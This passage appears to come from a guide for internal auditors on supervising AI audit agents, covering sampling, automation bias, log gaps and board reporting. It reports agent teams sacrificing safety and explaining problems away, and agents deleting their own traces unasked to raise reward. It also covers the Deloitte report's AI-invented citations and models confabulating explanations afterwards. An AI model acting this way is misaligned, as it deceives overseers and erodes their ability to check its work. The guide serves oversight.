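With 59 entries, for example, $0.95^{59}$ is about 0.049, so if the agent had missed 765 entries, the sample would have about a one-in-twenty chance of containing none of them. The true number of misses may be far lower, or zero, but the reviewer can't establish that from so small a sample. To rule out as few as ten misses with the same confidence, the reviewer would have to examine nearly 4,000 entries.

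The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The reviewer picks the entries at random from the full list, and decides on the sample size beforehand. If the agent picks them, the formula does not apply. Recording the random seed, the number that starts the selection program, lets a colleague draw the same sample.
- The list is complete. An entry that the first tool never extracted has no chance of selection.
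- The sample is small compared with the list. For 59 out of 15,293 this is close enough. For a clean sample of 59 out of the 104 anomalies, the formula gives a bound of about five misses, but an exact calculation lowers it to three.
- The reviewer recognises every miss in the sample.

The last assumption is the least realistic. If the reviewer recognises each miss with probability $r$, the bound becomes roughly $p/r$. If the reviewer notices only half of the misses, a clean sample of 59 gives a bound of about 10%, or some 1,500 entries.

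If the reviewer finds a miss, the bound for a sample of 59 rises to about 8%, or roughly 1,190 entries. The cause of the miss is more useful than the new bound. If the agent treated a blank approval field as an approval, for example, the auditors can search all 15,293 entries for blank fields and fix every mistake of that kind.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find a single fraud. A sample of 59 has a 0.4% chance of including any particular entry, and a sample of 299 has a 2% chance. To look for fraud, the reviewer should deliberately pick entries that a dishonest employee might have designed to pass, such as several small amounts that add up to one large one. These don't count towards the random sample, so the workpaper should list them separately.

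### How often people catch an AI system's mistakes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. An error of commission is following wrong advice, for example by reporting a legitimate journal entry because the agent flagged it. An error of omission is missing a problem that the tool did not flag, such as a false entry among the 15,293.

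An experiment with auditors closely resembles reviewing an agent's work, though it involved ordinary data analysis instead of AI. For *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (2026), Li, Gold, Brazel and Leiby gave 173 audit practitioners an analysis of a company's sales. Most of the data looked normal, but one section was inconsistent in a way that could point to fraud. One group read that they had developed the analysis themselves, and another read that they had inherited it from someone else. A third group inherited it with a memo on how that person had developed it.

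AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that 54% of those who had developed the analysis said more work was needed and took the matter to their boss or the company's management. Among those who had inherited the analysis, 26% said more work was needed without the memo and 34% with it. Brazel calls the 34% "substantially better" in the announcement by his university, NC State (2025). If the groups were equal in size, the eight-point difference is about five people, so the memo's benefit is uncertain. The difference between 54% and 26% is about sixteen people, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

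The researchers attribute the drop to a weaker sense of ownership. An auditor who reviews an agent's workpaper did not do the analysis and may not have chosen the rule behind it.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with ratings suggested by an AI system. Of the 40 suggestions, 12 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

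The harm looks much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI support, and in 67 of them they changed their initial judgment to match the AI's advice. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a right answer in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change that share but seemed to make the errors larger. The 7% is not comparable with the radiologists' figures, because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, while the radiologists' figures cover only wrong suggestions. The pathology experts had also committed to an estimate before they saw the advice, which may have protected them.

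Knowing that work came from an AI system can make reviewers less likely to correct certain kinds of error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed teachers a piece of student work with a wrong grade and told them that either a fellow teacher or an AI system had given it. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part. They corrected lenient grades at similar rates whoever had supposedly given them, but were less likely to correct a harsh grade when they thought it came from an AI system. Teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Megalokonomou attributes this to people reading strictness as competence. If auditors react the same way, an agent that reports many exceptions may look rigorous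 and get less scrutiny than it should.

Some laboratory results probably exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. When experts did something close to their real job, the bias was much weaker or absent. That is encouraging for auditors, although the radiologists and teachers were also experts working on familiar tasks.

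There is less evidence on errors of omission, which matter most for cleared entries. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares West Point cadets with the general public, reports that under 10% of cases in either group involved automation bias. But participants always saw a recommendation before they could revise their answer, so the study could not test whether people miss problems that a system does not flag.

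Too many false alarms can also make reviewers less careful. In an experiment by Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020), practising auditors showed less scepticism towards red flags when a data analysis tool produced more false positives. A reviewer who opens 30 of the 104 lower-risk anomalies and finds them all harmless may well skim the rest.

### Designing a better review

The simplest improvement is to hide the agent's decision at first. The reviewer sees a journal entry and the rule, decides whether to flag the entry, and then compares that decision with the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this approach, called cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance. The sample should also include some of the 127 anomalies, because a reviewer who sees only cleared entries will guess that the agent cleared each one.

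*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that cognitive forcing through compulsory checks can take up scarce time, become a formality, or make people more attached to a mistaken first opinion. It does not assume that results from other fields will hold for professional accountants. Hiding the decision is therefore better suited to a sample of 59 than to every entry.

An audit function can also measure what share of misses its reviewers recognise. Suppose a colleague adds 20 invented misses to the review sample and the reviewer catches 15. The recognition rate is then roughly 0.75, which raises the bound for a clean sample of 59 from about 5% to 6.6%, or some 1,010 entries. Twenty planted misses give only a rough estimate, and invented mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones. The colleague must plant them in a copy, never in the ledger, and remove them before anyone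 uses the results. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a similar experiment. Researchers put 36 errors into a paper written by AI agents and gave reviewers an hour to find them.

Correcting an agent's decision should take no more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it took extra work. If approving an entry takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form, reviewers will reject fewer entries. A short reason chosen from a list would usually be enough to document a rejection.

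Telling reviewers that the agent makes mistakes takes little effort, but it may have little effect. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of the people who received a warning later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those who received no warning. These figures are self-reported, and the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly.

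Reviewers also learn from doing the work themselves. In an experiment with staff auditors, Carrasco (2016) planted mechanical errors in workpapers. Auditors who had first done some basic audit tasks found more errors than those who only reviewed. If agents take over all the basic testing, junior auditors may lose the practice that would make them good reviewers. An audit function could prevent this by having each junior auditor test a few dozen entries by hand every quarter. The results would also provide known answers for checking the agent.

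Some auditors make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it came from an AI system. Researchers who studied experienced auditors attribute this to a threat to professional identity (Illinois CPA Society, 2026), and Gies Business (2026) describes it as an unhelpful way of coping. A supervisor should therefore also ask for a reason when an auditor dismisses one of the 23 high-risk cases.

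### The Deloitte Australia report

The mistakes in a 2025 case were easy to recognise once somebody looked for them. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned Deloitte in December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and IT system through which it penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. Deloitte called the result an independent assurance review, but it was external consultancy work, not internal audit. The fee was A$440,000, according to Newsday (2025).

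The department published Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025. On 22 August a journalist wrote to the department about errors found by Chris Rudge (Fortune, 2025), a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney. The report referred repeatedly to two books it attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that did not appear to exist, and it included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

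The department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and it later confirmed that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a review of the whole report. Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary, and said that its findings and recommendations did not change. The department asked Deloitte to refund the last instalment of its fee, 97,587.11 dollars, partly because Deloitte had not followed its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI.

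The published letters do not describe Deloitte's review before delivery, so it is unclear whether anyone checked the citations. Searching a library catalogue for Crawford's books would have caught two of the false references. Deloitte described the AI's work on citations as a publishing task, and a firm may well review such tasks less carefully than its analysis. An audit agent that fills in a workpaper's references does similar work, and a wrong reference can leave a finding without evidence.

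One error that was harder to catch involved a real article by Terry Carney, which the report cited under the wrong title to support a recommendation about system design. According to the journalist's letter, the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. A reviewer who only confirmed that the article existed would have missed this. Similarly, the reviewer of the journal-entry workpaper has to open and read log entry 12, not just confirm that it exists.

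In another letter, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations demanded a check of every reference before Deloitte delivered the report again. An audit function can require the same check before it issues any report that an agent helped write. The problem has continued, and MY-CPE reports that EY also withdrew a report after researchers found AI hallucinations in it.

### Agents that review other agents

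A second agent can read all 15,293 cleared entries, and its review can go into the file, but the Standards allow it only as an aid to a person's review. Standard 12.3 permits the chief audit executive to delegate supervision to "appropriate and qualified individuals", and Standard 14.6 requires the auditors and the supervisor to review the documentation. The IIA does suggest that functions without a separate supervisor consider checklists or automated tools to help oversee conformance.

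A second agent helps most when its mistakes differ from those of the first. If the first agent misses 100 items and a second agent that makes unrelated mistakes catches 80% of them, 20 remain. But if 60 of the items were missed because both agents misread the rule in the same way, the second can catch only 80% of the other 40, and 68 remain. Two agents that run on the same model with similar instructions are likely to share some misreadings. For the 15,293 entries, a better second check is a plain script that applies the written rule without interpreting it. A second agent is more useful for the 104, where the first agent had to judge how serious each anomaly was.

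A reviewing agent can also give too much weight to what it reads. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports that an AI agent's readiness to accept false findings depended on their stated source, though the comparison was not perfectly controlled. An audit function could guard against this by giving the reviewing agent the evidence and the rule, but not the first agent's conclusion.

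The most relevant evidence on teams of agents comes from *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), which compared single agents with teams on two software tasks and ten consulting proposals, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In the software tasks, each team had one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

In the first software task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%. Treating only those 27 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The researchers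 wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. In the second software task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A model's result on one task was therefore a poor guide to how a team of agents using that model would do on another.

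Review by other agents did not reliably help. The researchers tried giving each programmer a dedicated reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everyone. In each version, a programmer could not finish a piece of work until the reviewer approved it. Telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not make the results more reliable. A group chat helped in some cases.

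Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and more likely to ignore a problem, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Across the models, a single agent's sepsis program caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team's. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to four points and was no longer statistically significant. The AI model that classified these behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its classifications, although it had to support each one with a quotation. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well for the news recommender.

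Two measures worked best in combination. The manager wrote a document that set out the safety requirements for the whole system, and appointed one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file. Together, these brought the teams back to the single agents' level with every model on the sepsis task, and with all but one model on the news task, where the exception still fell eight points short. The safety lead made testing and fixing more common, but the document did not. The researchers infer that the document made the agents more cautious.

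These results apply only in part to auditing. The software tasks forced a choice between safety and cost, whereas an auditor can usually meet the criteria and finish the work, even if time is short. The researchers measured which goal the teams gave up rather than how many mistakes the reviewers spotted, so an agent might still be good at finding a wrongly cleared journal entry. The consulting proposals are more like audit reports. For the one model with a clear gap between the team and the single agent on these proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the team's score back above the single agent's. However, another AI model scored the proposals, and it scored them for ethics rather than accuracy. All the agents were Claude models.

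Like these teams, the journal-entry search divides its work. If separate agents extract the entries, pick out the anomalies and rank them, each can do its own step properly while nobody checks the whole. The engagement supervisor already has the authority that the safety lead was given, and can use it to test the three steps together. Before the real run, an auditor could add ten false entries to a copy of the ledger, run all three steps and count how many are ranked among the high-risk cases. If only six are, the auditor can use the log to find which agent lost the other four.

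## Finding and repairing gaps in the record

An auditor can tell which agent lost those four journal entries only if the log covers the step where they disappeared. Logs often have gaps, and reading the log alone is a poor way to find them.

An agent's conclusion can be right even when the record has a gap, so whoever finds the gap has to establish separately whether the work was right and whether the file supports it. Suppose an agent finds a valid approval for a payment just as the recorder fails. The payment is still legitimate, but nobody can show that from the file. A decision can also be wrong even when the log is complete.

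### Gaps and their causes

The cause of a gap usually determines the repair:

| Cause | How it shows | What it weakens | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never recorded: an auditor used an unapproved tool | The workpaper contains analysis with no run number or source | Every result that relies on the analysis | Redo the analysis with an approved tool or by hand |
| Never recorded: a tool call bypassed the log | The source system has a record of a search that the log lacks | The decision on that item, and perhaps others that relied on the same tool | Redo the decision, then fix the recorder |
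| Never recorded: the agent cleared an item without logging the decision | The logged decisions don't add up to the number of items | The statement that all other items were in order | Retest the missing items |
| Recorded, but nobody can tell who acted | People and agents share a login, or the file has only the edited version of an agent's text | Any judgment that needed an auditor | Have a named auditor review the judgment again, and give each agent its own account |
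| Recorded, but unreadable | Finding the evidence for a conclusion means searching the whole log | The conclusion, until someone links it to its evidence | Add the links and open each one |
| Recorded, but out of reach | A vendor holds the log, or its export omits the content | Every result with no other support | Request the full content, and keep a copy in future |
| Recorded, then lost | A link leads nowhere, or to data that has changed since the test | Results that depend on the old data | Look for backups and other copies, or redo the work from surviving evidence |

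### Work that never reached the log

Unrecorded work in an unapproved tool is the hardest gap to find because there is no agent log to examine. An auditor might paste forty supplier contracts into a personal chatbot account and copy the summary into the workpaper, where it looks like the auditor's own reading. Unclear expectations, which Markovic reports as the most common obstacle, make this more likely. A supervisor can ask how the auditor produced each analysis, and the IT department may be able to see which AI services people visited. The auditors also have to find out whether anyone exposed confidential information, because Standard 5.2 requires them to manage that risk.

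Approved products can leave gaps too. In August 2025 Microsoft fixed a fault that had caused customers' audit logs to omit details of some files used by Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025). The incident record in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) lists no direct harm. Zack Korman, who publicised the fault, warns in Pistachio's *Copilot broke your audit log* that logs from before 18 August may be incomplete. He reports that Microsoft told him it had no plans to disclose this. An audit function that used Copilot at the time may therefore have incomplete records without knowing it.

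Another Microsoft product, Copilot Studio, lets organisations build their own agents. In *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, Knowles (2026) describes how researchers at the monitoring company Datadog changed a test agent, waited 24 hours and checked whether the log had recorded the changes. Four kinds of administrative change, such as publishing a new version, were missing. Microsoft fixed all four by early October 2025. When Datadog repeated the test in November, two were missing again, and in March 2026 the product still did not log them consistently. Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce the problem. An agent's owner who relies on such a log to notice changes should therefore make a harmless change every so often and check the next day that the log has recorded it.

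Vendors also release some agents before their compliance tools cover them. According to the March 2026 version of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, the company's audit logs, compliance interface and data exports left out all activity in its agent Cowork. Anthropic advised customers who needed an audit trail not to use Cowork for regulated work. Its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* later announced trial coverage, which excludes sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. An old version of the desktop program can also leave a gap, because Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* sets a minimum version for sending events to a customer's monitoring system. Auditors therefore have to check coverage for the exact product, version and way of running it.

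*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest picture of what vendors disclose. It covers public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Ten agents provided detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. For many enterprise agents, it was unclear from public information whether a customer could monitor individual runs.

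These figures measure what developers disclose, which can differ from what their products log. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and only four developers sent substantive comments on their entries. The index also excludes agents built for a single field, which probably rules out most audit software. Before buying an agent, auditors can ask the vendor for the complete log of a sample run.

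Missing decisions are easier to find than missing steps. If the agent tested 127 payments and the log contains 125 decisions, two payments need retesting. But if the log has no entry for the supervisor's approval, either nobody approved the plan or the recorder failed to log the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that telling these cases apart may require explicit markers for the start and end of each phase of a run, though they consider this an open problem.

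### Records that exist but don't help

If an agent runs under an auditor's login, the payment system will record that the auditor opened payment 84, even if the agent opened it. A supplier's portal may also be unable to tell the agent from the auditor, because six of the 30 agents in the index identify themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would. Only seven of the 30 publish stable identifiers that a website can check.

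A separate account for the agent solves most of this for future runs. Some products also record more about who acted. According to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, Cowork can report whether each action was approved manually or automatically, along with a user identifier that matches the one in its compliance records. For past work, a named auditor has to review the judgment again and sign with the date of the new review.

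Editing can also hide who made a judgment. Suppose an agent drafts "Nine payments had no valid approval", and an auditor changes it to "The payments team knowingly released nine payments without valid approval." If the file contains only the final sentence, a reviewer will search the log for evidence of "knowingly" and find none. Saving the agent's draft lets the reviewer see that the auditor added "knowingly" and ask what it is based on.

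Nian and colleagues report a method for identifying which agent wrote a text from the text alone, by hiding a statistical signal in each agent's writing. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87% of tokens to the right agent, but in another test, with all identifiers removed, agent-level attribution was only about 22 to 24%. Someone has to set up the signal before the agent writes, so the method cannot help with existing workpapers.

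An unreadable log is usually the easiest gap to repair because the evidence already exists. The auditor lists the decisions with their log entries, adds the entry numbers to the findings and opens each link. If no entry supports a finding, the evidence is missing and the auditor has to retest the finding.

Auditors may be unable to get a vendor's log even when the vendor offers an export. According to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*, only the owners of an organisation's account can export these logs, and the export goes back 180 days. It contains identifiers for chats but not their titles or contents, which need a separate data export. An auditor who waits until an external assessment to request the log of a run on 18 November 2026 will probably be too late, because the export stops covering that run in May 2027. Exporting everything when the engagement closes avoids this. If several vendors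 are involved, each may hold only part of the trace, so the auditors need an export from each one.

Data in the source system can disappear while the log stays intact. Suppose the agent accepted an email because the sender was on the list of budget holders. If the company has since updated the list, the link in the workpaper opens the new version. The auditors might find the old names in a backup or in the personnel department's appointment letters.

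### A test for the supervisor

A supervisor can look for most of these gaps in an afternoon:

1. Pick one reported finding, and pick one cleared item at random from the full list.
2. Trace the finding from the sentence in the report to the workpaper, the log entry and the original document. Open the document in the source system as well as any copy in the log.
3. Trace the cleared item in the same way, starting from its row in the list.
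4. Ask the IT department for the source system's own record of everything the agent's account opened or searched during the run. The request should not go through the department under audit.
5. Convert both sets of times to the same time zone and compare the record with the log. Software can match the entries for the whole run, so the comparison need not stop at two items.

Suppose the supervisor picks payment 84, whose trace looks fine but is missing a search. The log shows that the agent searched the email system and found the budget holder's approval. The payment system's record shows that the agent had searched there for the approval seventeen seconds earlier. The supervisor repeats that search and finds no approval in the payment system, so the agent had fallen back on weaker evidence. The supervisor can now decide whether an email should count.

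The agent log alone could not have revealed the missing search. When a recorder misses a search, it usually leaves no sign of it, and a hash chain links only the entries that were recorded. The payment system keeps its own record using separate software, so a fault in the agent's recorder does not affect that record.

The two records can differ for several reasons:

| Where the action appears | Likely explanation |
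|---|---|
| Only in the source system's record | The recorder missed it, or someone else used the agent's account |
| Only in the agent log | The source system failed to log it, or the agent read a saved copy elsewhere |
| In both | The action took place, though the agent may have misjudged what it found |
| In neither | No such action took place, or both records missed it |

Many systems log changes to data but not reads, so someone may have to turn on read logging before the engagement begins. The agent's log and the source system's log are also less independent if the same administrator can edit both. Matching entries between them is more reliable when the agent's tools pass an identifier for each call to the source system, because two searches for the same invoice a second apart otherwise look alike.

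### How much an agent's log can miss

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) measured what goes missing when logging software breaks down. The experiment replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system that kept a true count of the actions, between 316 and 353 per run. In the main test, Theodoro shut down the two programs that forwarded the logs and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. The agent's own log was incomplete in all 277 runs analysed, typically missing 62 actions. The log was complete in all 58 runs in which nothing interrupted the forwarding programs.

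The outages were deliberate and took up a large part of runs that lasted only about two minutes, so an ordinary audit log will probably miss a smaller share of events. Agents can also remove entries themselves. Theodoro cites an earlier study in which agents deleted parts of their own traces when asked to, and sometimes unasked when doing so raised their reward.

Combining records helps, but some actions may be missing from all of them. Theodoro estimated how many with capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose the agent log contains 500 reads of the payment system, the payment system's record contains 540, and 450 appear in both. The agent log therefore caught 450 of the 540 reads in the other record, or five in six. If it caught five in six of all reads, there were 600 in total. The two records together contain 590, which leaves about ten that neither recorded.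 The same answer comes from multiplying the 50 reads found only in the agent log by the 90 found only in the other record, and dividing by the 450 in both:

$$\frac{50 \times 90}{450} = 10$$

The method assumes that the two records miss actions independently. Theodoro's best estimates compared the logs with the final state of the data, which showed only about 60% of the actions because later steps had overwritten or undone the rest. The estimated range still contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs, compared with 10 when Theodoro used only the two logs that failed together. An incomplete second record is therefore still useful if it fails for different reasons than the first. Theodoro excluded 23 other runs, mostly because of timing problems. Counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%.

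An audit agent with read-only access changes no data, so reviewers can't examine its work by looking at the final state of the source system. They have to use the system's access record instead. Nobody has tested how well that works for audit agents.

The estimate can also fail without warning. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs a fifth more likely to lose actions that the final state could not show. The range then contained the true count in 18.7% of trials instead of about 95%, although it was hardly any wider. In another test, an agent ran 86% of its actions through a tool that executed many operations in one call, and the logs recorded only the call. An audit agent that opens a hundred invoices with one script could leave a similar gap. Even a good estimate doesn't identify the missing reads. It can help a supervisor decide whether to redo a run, but it can't repair the file.

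### Why asking the model afterwards doesn't restore the record

Asking the agent why it cleared payment 84 is not a reliable way to fill a gap in the record, because a language model keeps no memory of a run beyond the text that someone saved from it. If the model has the saved conversation, it can find and quote the relevant entry, but any reader could do the same with a text search. Without the conversation, the model has to guess. It can easily produce a plausible answer, such as "The budget holder approved the payment by email", because its training data includes a lot of text about how companies work. The vendor may also have replaced the model, so a different one may be answering.

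Nian and colleagues note that later recovery cannot add fields that nobody captured. The model's answer can still give the auditors a lead. If it mentions an email and they find it, the email is evidence that the payment had approval, but not that the agent ever opened the email. The auditors can then support the conclusion about the payment, though they still don't know how the agent reached its decision.

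### When the report has already gone out

Suppose the payments report issued in December concluded that approval controls work, with nine exceptions. In February the supervisor discovers that the log contains decisions for only 107 of the 127 payments, because the recorder failed before the last 20.

The auditors should first preserve the remaining evidence by suspending automatic deletion, exporting vendor logs before they expire, and copying the agent's instructions, settings and any notes in its long-term memory. They should also write down who found the gap and when. Anything they add to the file should carry the date it was actually written, so that later readers don't mistake a reconstruction for an original record.

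An auditor then uses the invoices, delivery notes and approvals to retest the 20 payments, applying the same rule as the agent. The auditors can't assume that these payments resemble the other 107. The recorder may have failed because some documents were unusually long, and the agent may also have misread those documents.

If all 20 payments have valid approvals, the December conclusion was right, and the file now has the evidence it lacked. If two have no approval, there are eleven exceptions instead of nine. That may not change the conclusion, unless one of those two payments went to a fictitious supplier.

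If the documents no longer exist, the auditors know only that between 9 and 29 of the 127 payments (7% to 23%) had no valid approval. If they would reach the same conclusion at 23%, they can keep it and explain the range. Otherwise they should limit the conclusion to the 107 payments they can support.

The Standards contain four duties that may now apply:

| Standard | When it applies | What it requires |
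|---|---|---|
| 11.4 | The final report contains a significant error or omission | The chief audit executive promptly gives corrected information to everyone who received the report |
| 4.1 | Auditors are unable to conform with a requirement | The chief audit executive documents and communicates the circumstance, the alternative actions, their impact and the rationale |
| 15.1 | The engagement did not conform with the Standards | The final report discloses which standard, why, and the effect on the findings and conclusions |
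| 12.1 | Nonconformance affects the overall scope or operation of the audit function | The chief audit executive discloses it and its impact to the board and senior management |

Standard 11.4 concerns errors and omissions in the report. If the retest confirms the results, the 20 missing log entries do not by themselves make the report's findings wrong. If it finds two more exceptions, the report might need a correction, depending on the significance criteria the chief audit executive has agreed with the board. The IIA suggests considering whether the mistake could have legal or regulatory consequences, or change the findings, conclusions, recommendations or action plans. It also advises the chief audit executive to identify the cause and prevent a repeat, which here means fixing the recorder.

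If the report states that the engagement conformed with the Standards, that statement may be a second error. Standard 12.3 requires the chief audit executive or supervisor to confirm that the workpapers adequately support the conclusions, and in December the workpapers did not. A chief audit executive could argue that the February retest fixes the problem, because Standard 14.6 sets no date by which the documentation must be complete. It would still be safer to tell the recipients about the gap, the retest and its result, which would take a paragraph.

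If the auditors cannot retest the payments, they cannot meet Standard 14.6 for those payments, and Standard 4.1 applies. The alternative action might be to test other payments from the same weeks. Since the report has gone out, the correction should include the details that Standard 15.1 requires.

A fault that affected 20 payments would rarely trigger disclosure under Standard 12.1. A recorder that had missed cleared items in every engagement since January, or a retention setting that had deleted a year of logs, probably would. The chief audit executive should then disclose the problem to the board without waiting for the next routine report. The IIA's *What happens if an organization does not conform with the new Standards?* adds that if the results of a function's quality programme do not support conformance, the function cannot use the conformance statement and must disclose the nonconformance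 to the appropriate stakeholders. The supervisor can find out how far the problem extends by repeating the comparison with source-system records for other engagements that used the same recorder.

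## Reporting agent work to the board and audit committee

A chief audit executive can disclose a failed recorder under Standard 12.1 only after someone finds the failure. In an ordinary quarter, the board learns about the audit function's work from routine reports, most of which Standards 8.1 and 8.3 require.

### What the Standards require the board to receive

Standard 8.1 requires the chief audit executive to give the board the information it needs for oversight, whether the board asks for it or the chief audit executive judges it valuable. It then lists specific items. Standard 8.3 covers the function's programme for checking and improving its own quality, and specifies which results go to the board.

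| What the board receives | Standard | What it could reveal about agents |
|---|---|---|
| The audit plan and budget, and significant changes to them | 8.1 | Spending on AI tools, though probably not which tests use them |
| Changes that may affect the function's mandate or charter | 8.1 | Very little |
| Potential impairments to independence | 8.1 | An agent that runs on a platform the audited department controls |
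| Results of audit work, including conclusions and themes | 8.1 | Nothing, unless the chief audit executive adds it |
| Results of the internal quality assessment, at least once a year | 8.3 | Workpapers that fall short of the Standards, and plans to fix them |
| Results of the external quality assessment, once complete | 8.3 | An outsider's view of the same problems |

None of these items requires the chief audit executive to state how much of the work agents did. Standard 15.1 doesn't either. It requires the final report on an engagement to include the objectives, scope, findings and conclusions, but not the tools used.

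Two other requirements come closer to covering agent work. Under Standard 9.4, the audit plan must identify the human, financial and technological resources it needs, so it should list an agent that does much of the testing. Under Standard 10.3, the chief audit executive must tell the board how technology limitations affect the function's effectiveness or efficiency. The board should therefore be told about a recorder that keeps dropping entries, but not necessarily about an agent that has cleared 6,000 transactions without obvious trouble.

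A chief audit executive could reasonably read the general duty in Standard 8.1 as covering agents anyway, since a board can hardly oversee a function without knowing how it tests. But then the executive, whose work the board oversees, decides whether to report agent work. Internal audit has no new binding rule to borrow from external auditing either. Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust* reports that the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board held eight roundtables on emerging technology and then chose to write non-authoritative guidance.

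The board can also request this information. The IIA has no power over boards, so it describes what they should do as "essential conditions" for an effective audit function. One of these, under Standard 8.3, is that the board approves the function's performance objectives at least once a year. A board that wants regular figures on agents can include them in those objectives.

### What a director cannot tell from a conclusion

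An audit committee that reads "controls over supplier payments are satisfactory, with nine exceptions" cannot tell from that sentence who tested the payments or how thoroughly anyone checked the work. An auditor may have tested all 127 payments by hand. An agent may have tested them and an auditor independently redone fifty, or the supervisor may have signed the agent's workpaper after reading only the nine exceptions.

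A normal report gives only the final results, so a director also can't tell how often the reviewers overruled the agent. If they changed its decision on 20 of those 50 payments, the other 77 need retesting. Payments that nobody could trace to their evidence are just as hard to spot, because they are counted in the total and the director won't know about them unless the auditors mention them.

Using one agent for several audits also creates a risk that the same mistake will affect several reports. Eight auditors who each test one factory will make different mistakes. If one agent tests all eight and accepts approvals from managers who have left the company, it will probably do so at every factory. The board might then treat eight satisfactory conclusions as independent of each other, even though they share the same weakness.

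### Whether boards are ready to ask

Most audit committees are at an early stage in overseeing AI of any kind. Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*, produced with the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), a US body for public company audit firms, draws on nearly 250 responses from audit committee chairs and members. AI governance was among their top three priorities, yet 82% described their oversight of it as emerging or limited, and 70% chose technology, including AI, as the skill that would most improve their committee. *Audit committees focusing on emerging risks like AI* (Cohn, 2026) reported the results in September.

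The 82% refers to oversight of AI across the whole company. Committees that have only begun to ask how the finance department uses AI have probably not yet asked about the auditors' own agents. The sample may also make the average board look further along than it is. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Committee Practices Report*, 89% of the 237 respondents to the previous edition sat on US boards and 72% on boards of companies worth more than $2 billion. If the new respondents are similar, smaller organisations could well be further behind.

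External auditors have a similar impression. Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI* (2026) reports that 57% of audit partners named AI governance among the biggest challenges for audit committees, while 51% named cybersecurity.

PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which covers about 600 directors of US public companies, describes boards as still developing the skills and information flows they need to govern AI. Among the 299 directors who wanted at least one colleague replaced, 39% gave insufficient expertise as a reason, up from 21% a year earlier. That group is about a fifth of everyone surveyed. Recruitment may not close the gap soon, because only 27% rated specialised expertise, in areas such as AI or cybersecurity, as very important in the next candidate, while 81% rated fit with the board's culture as very important.

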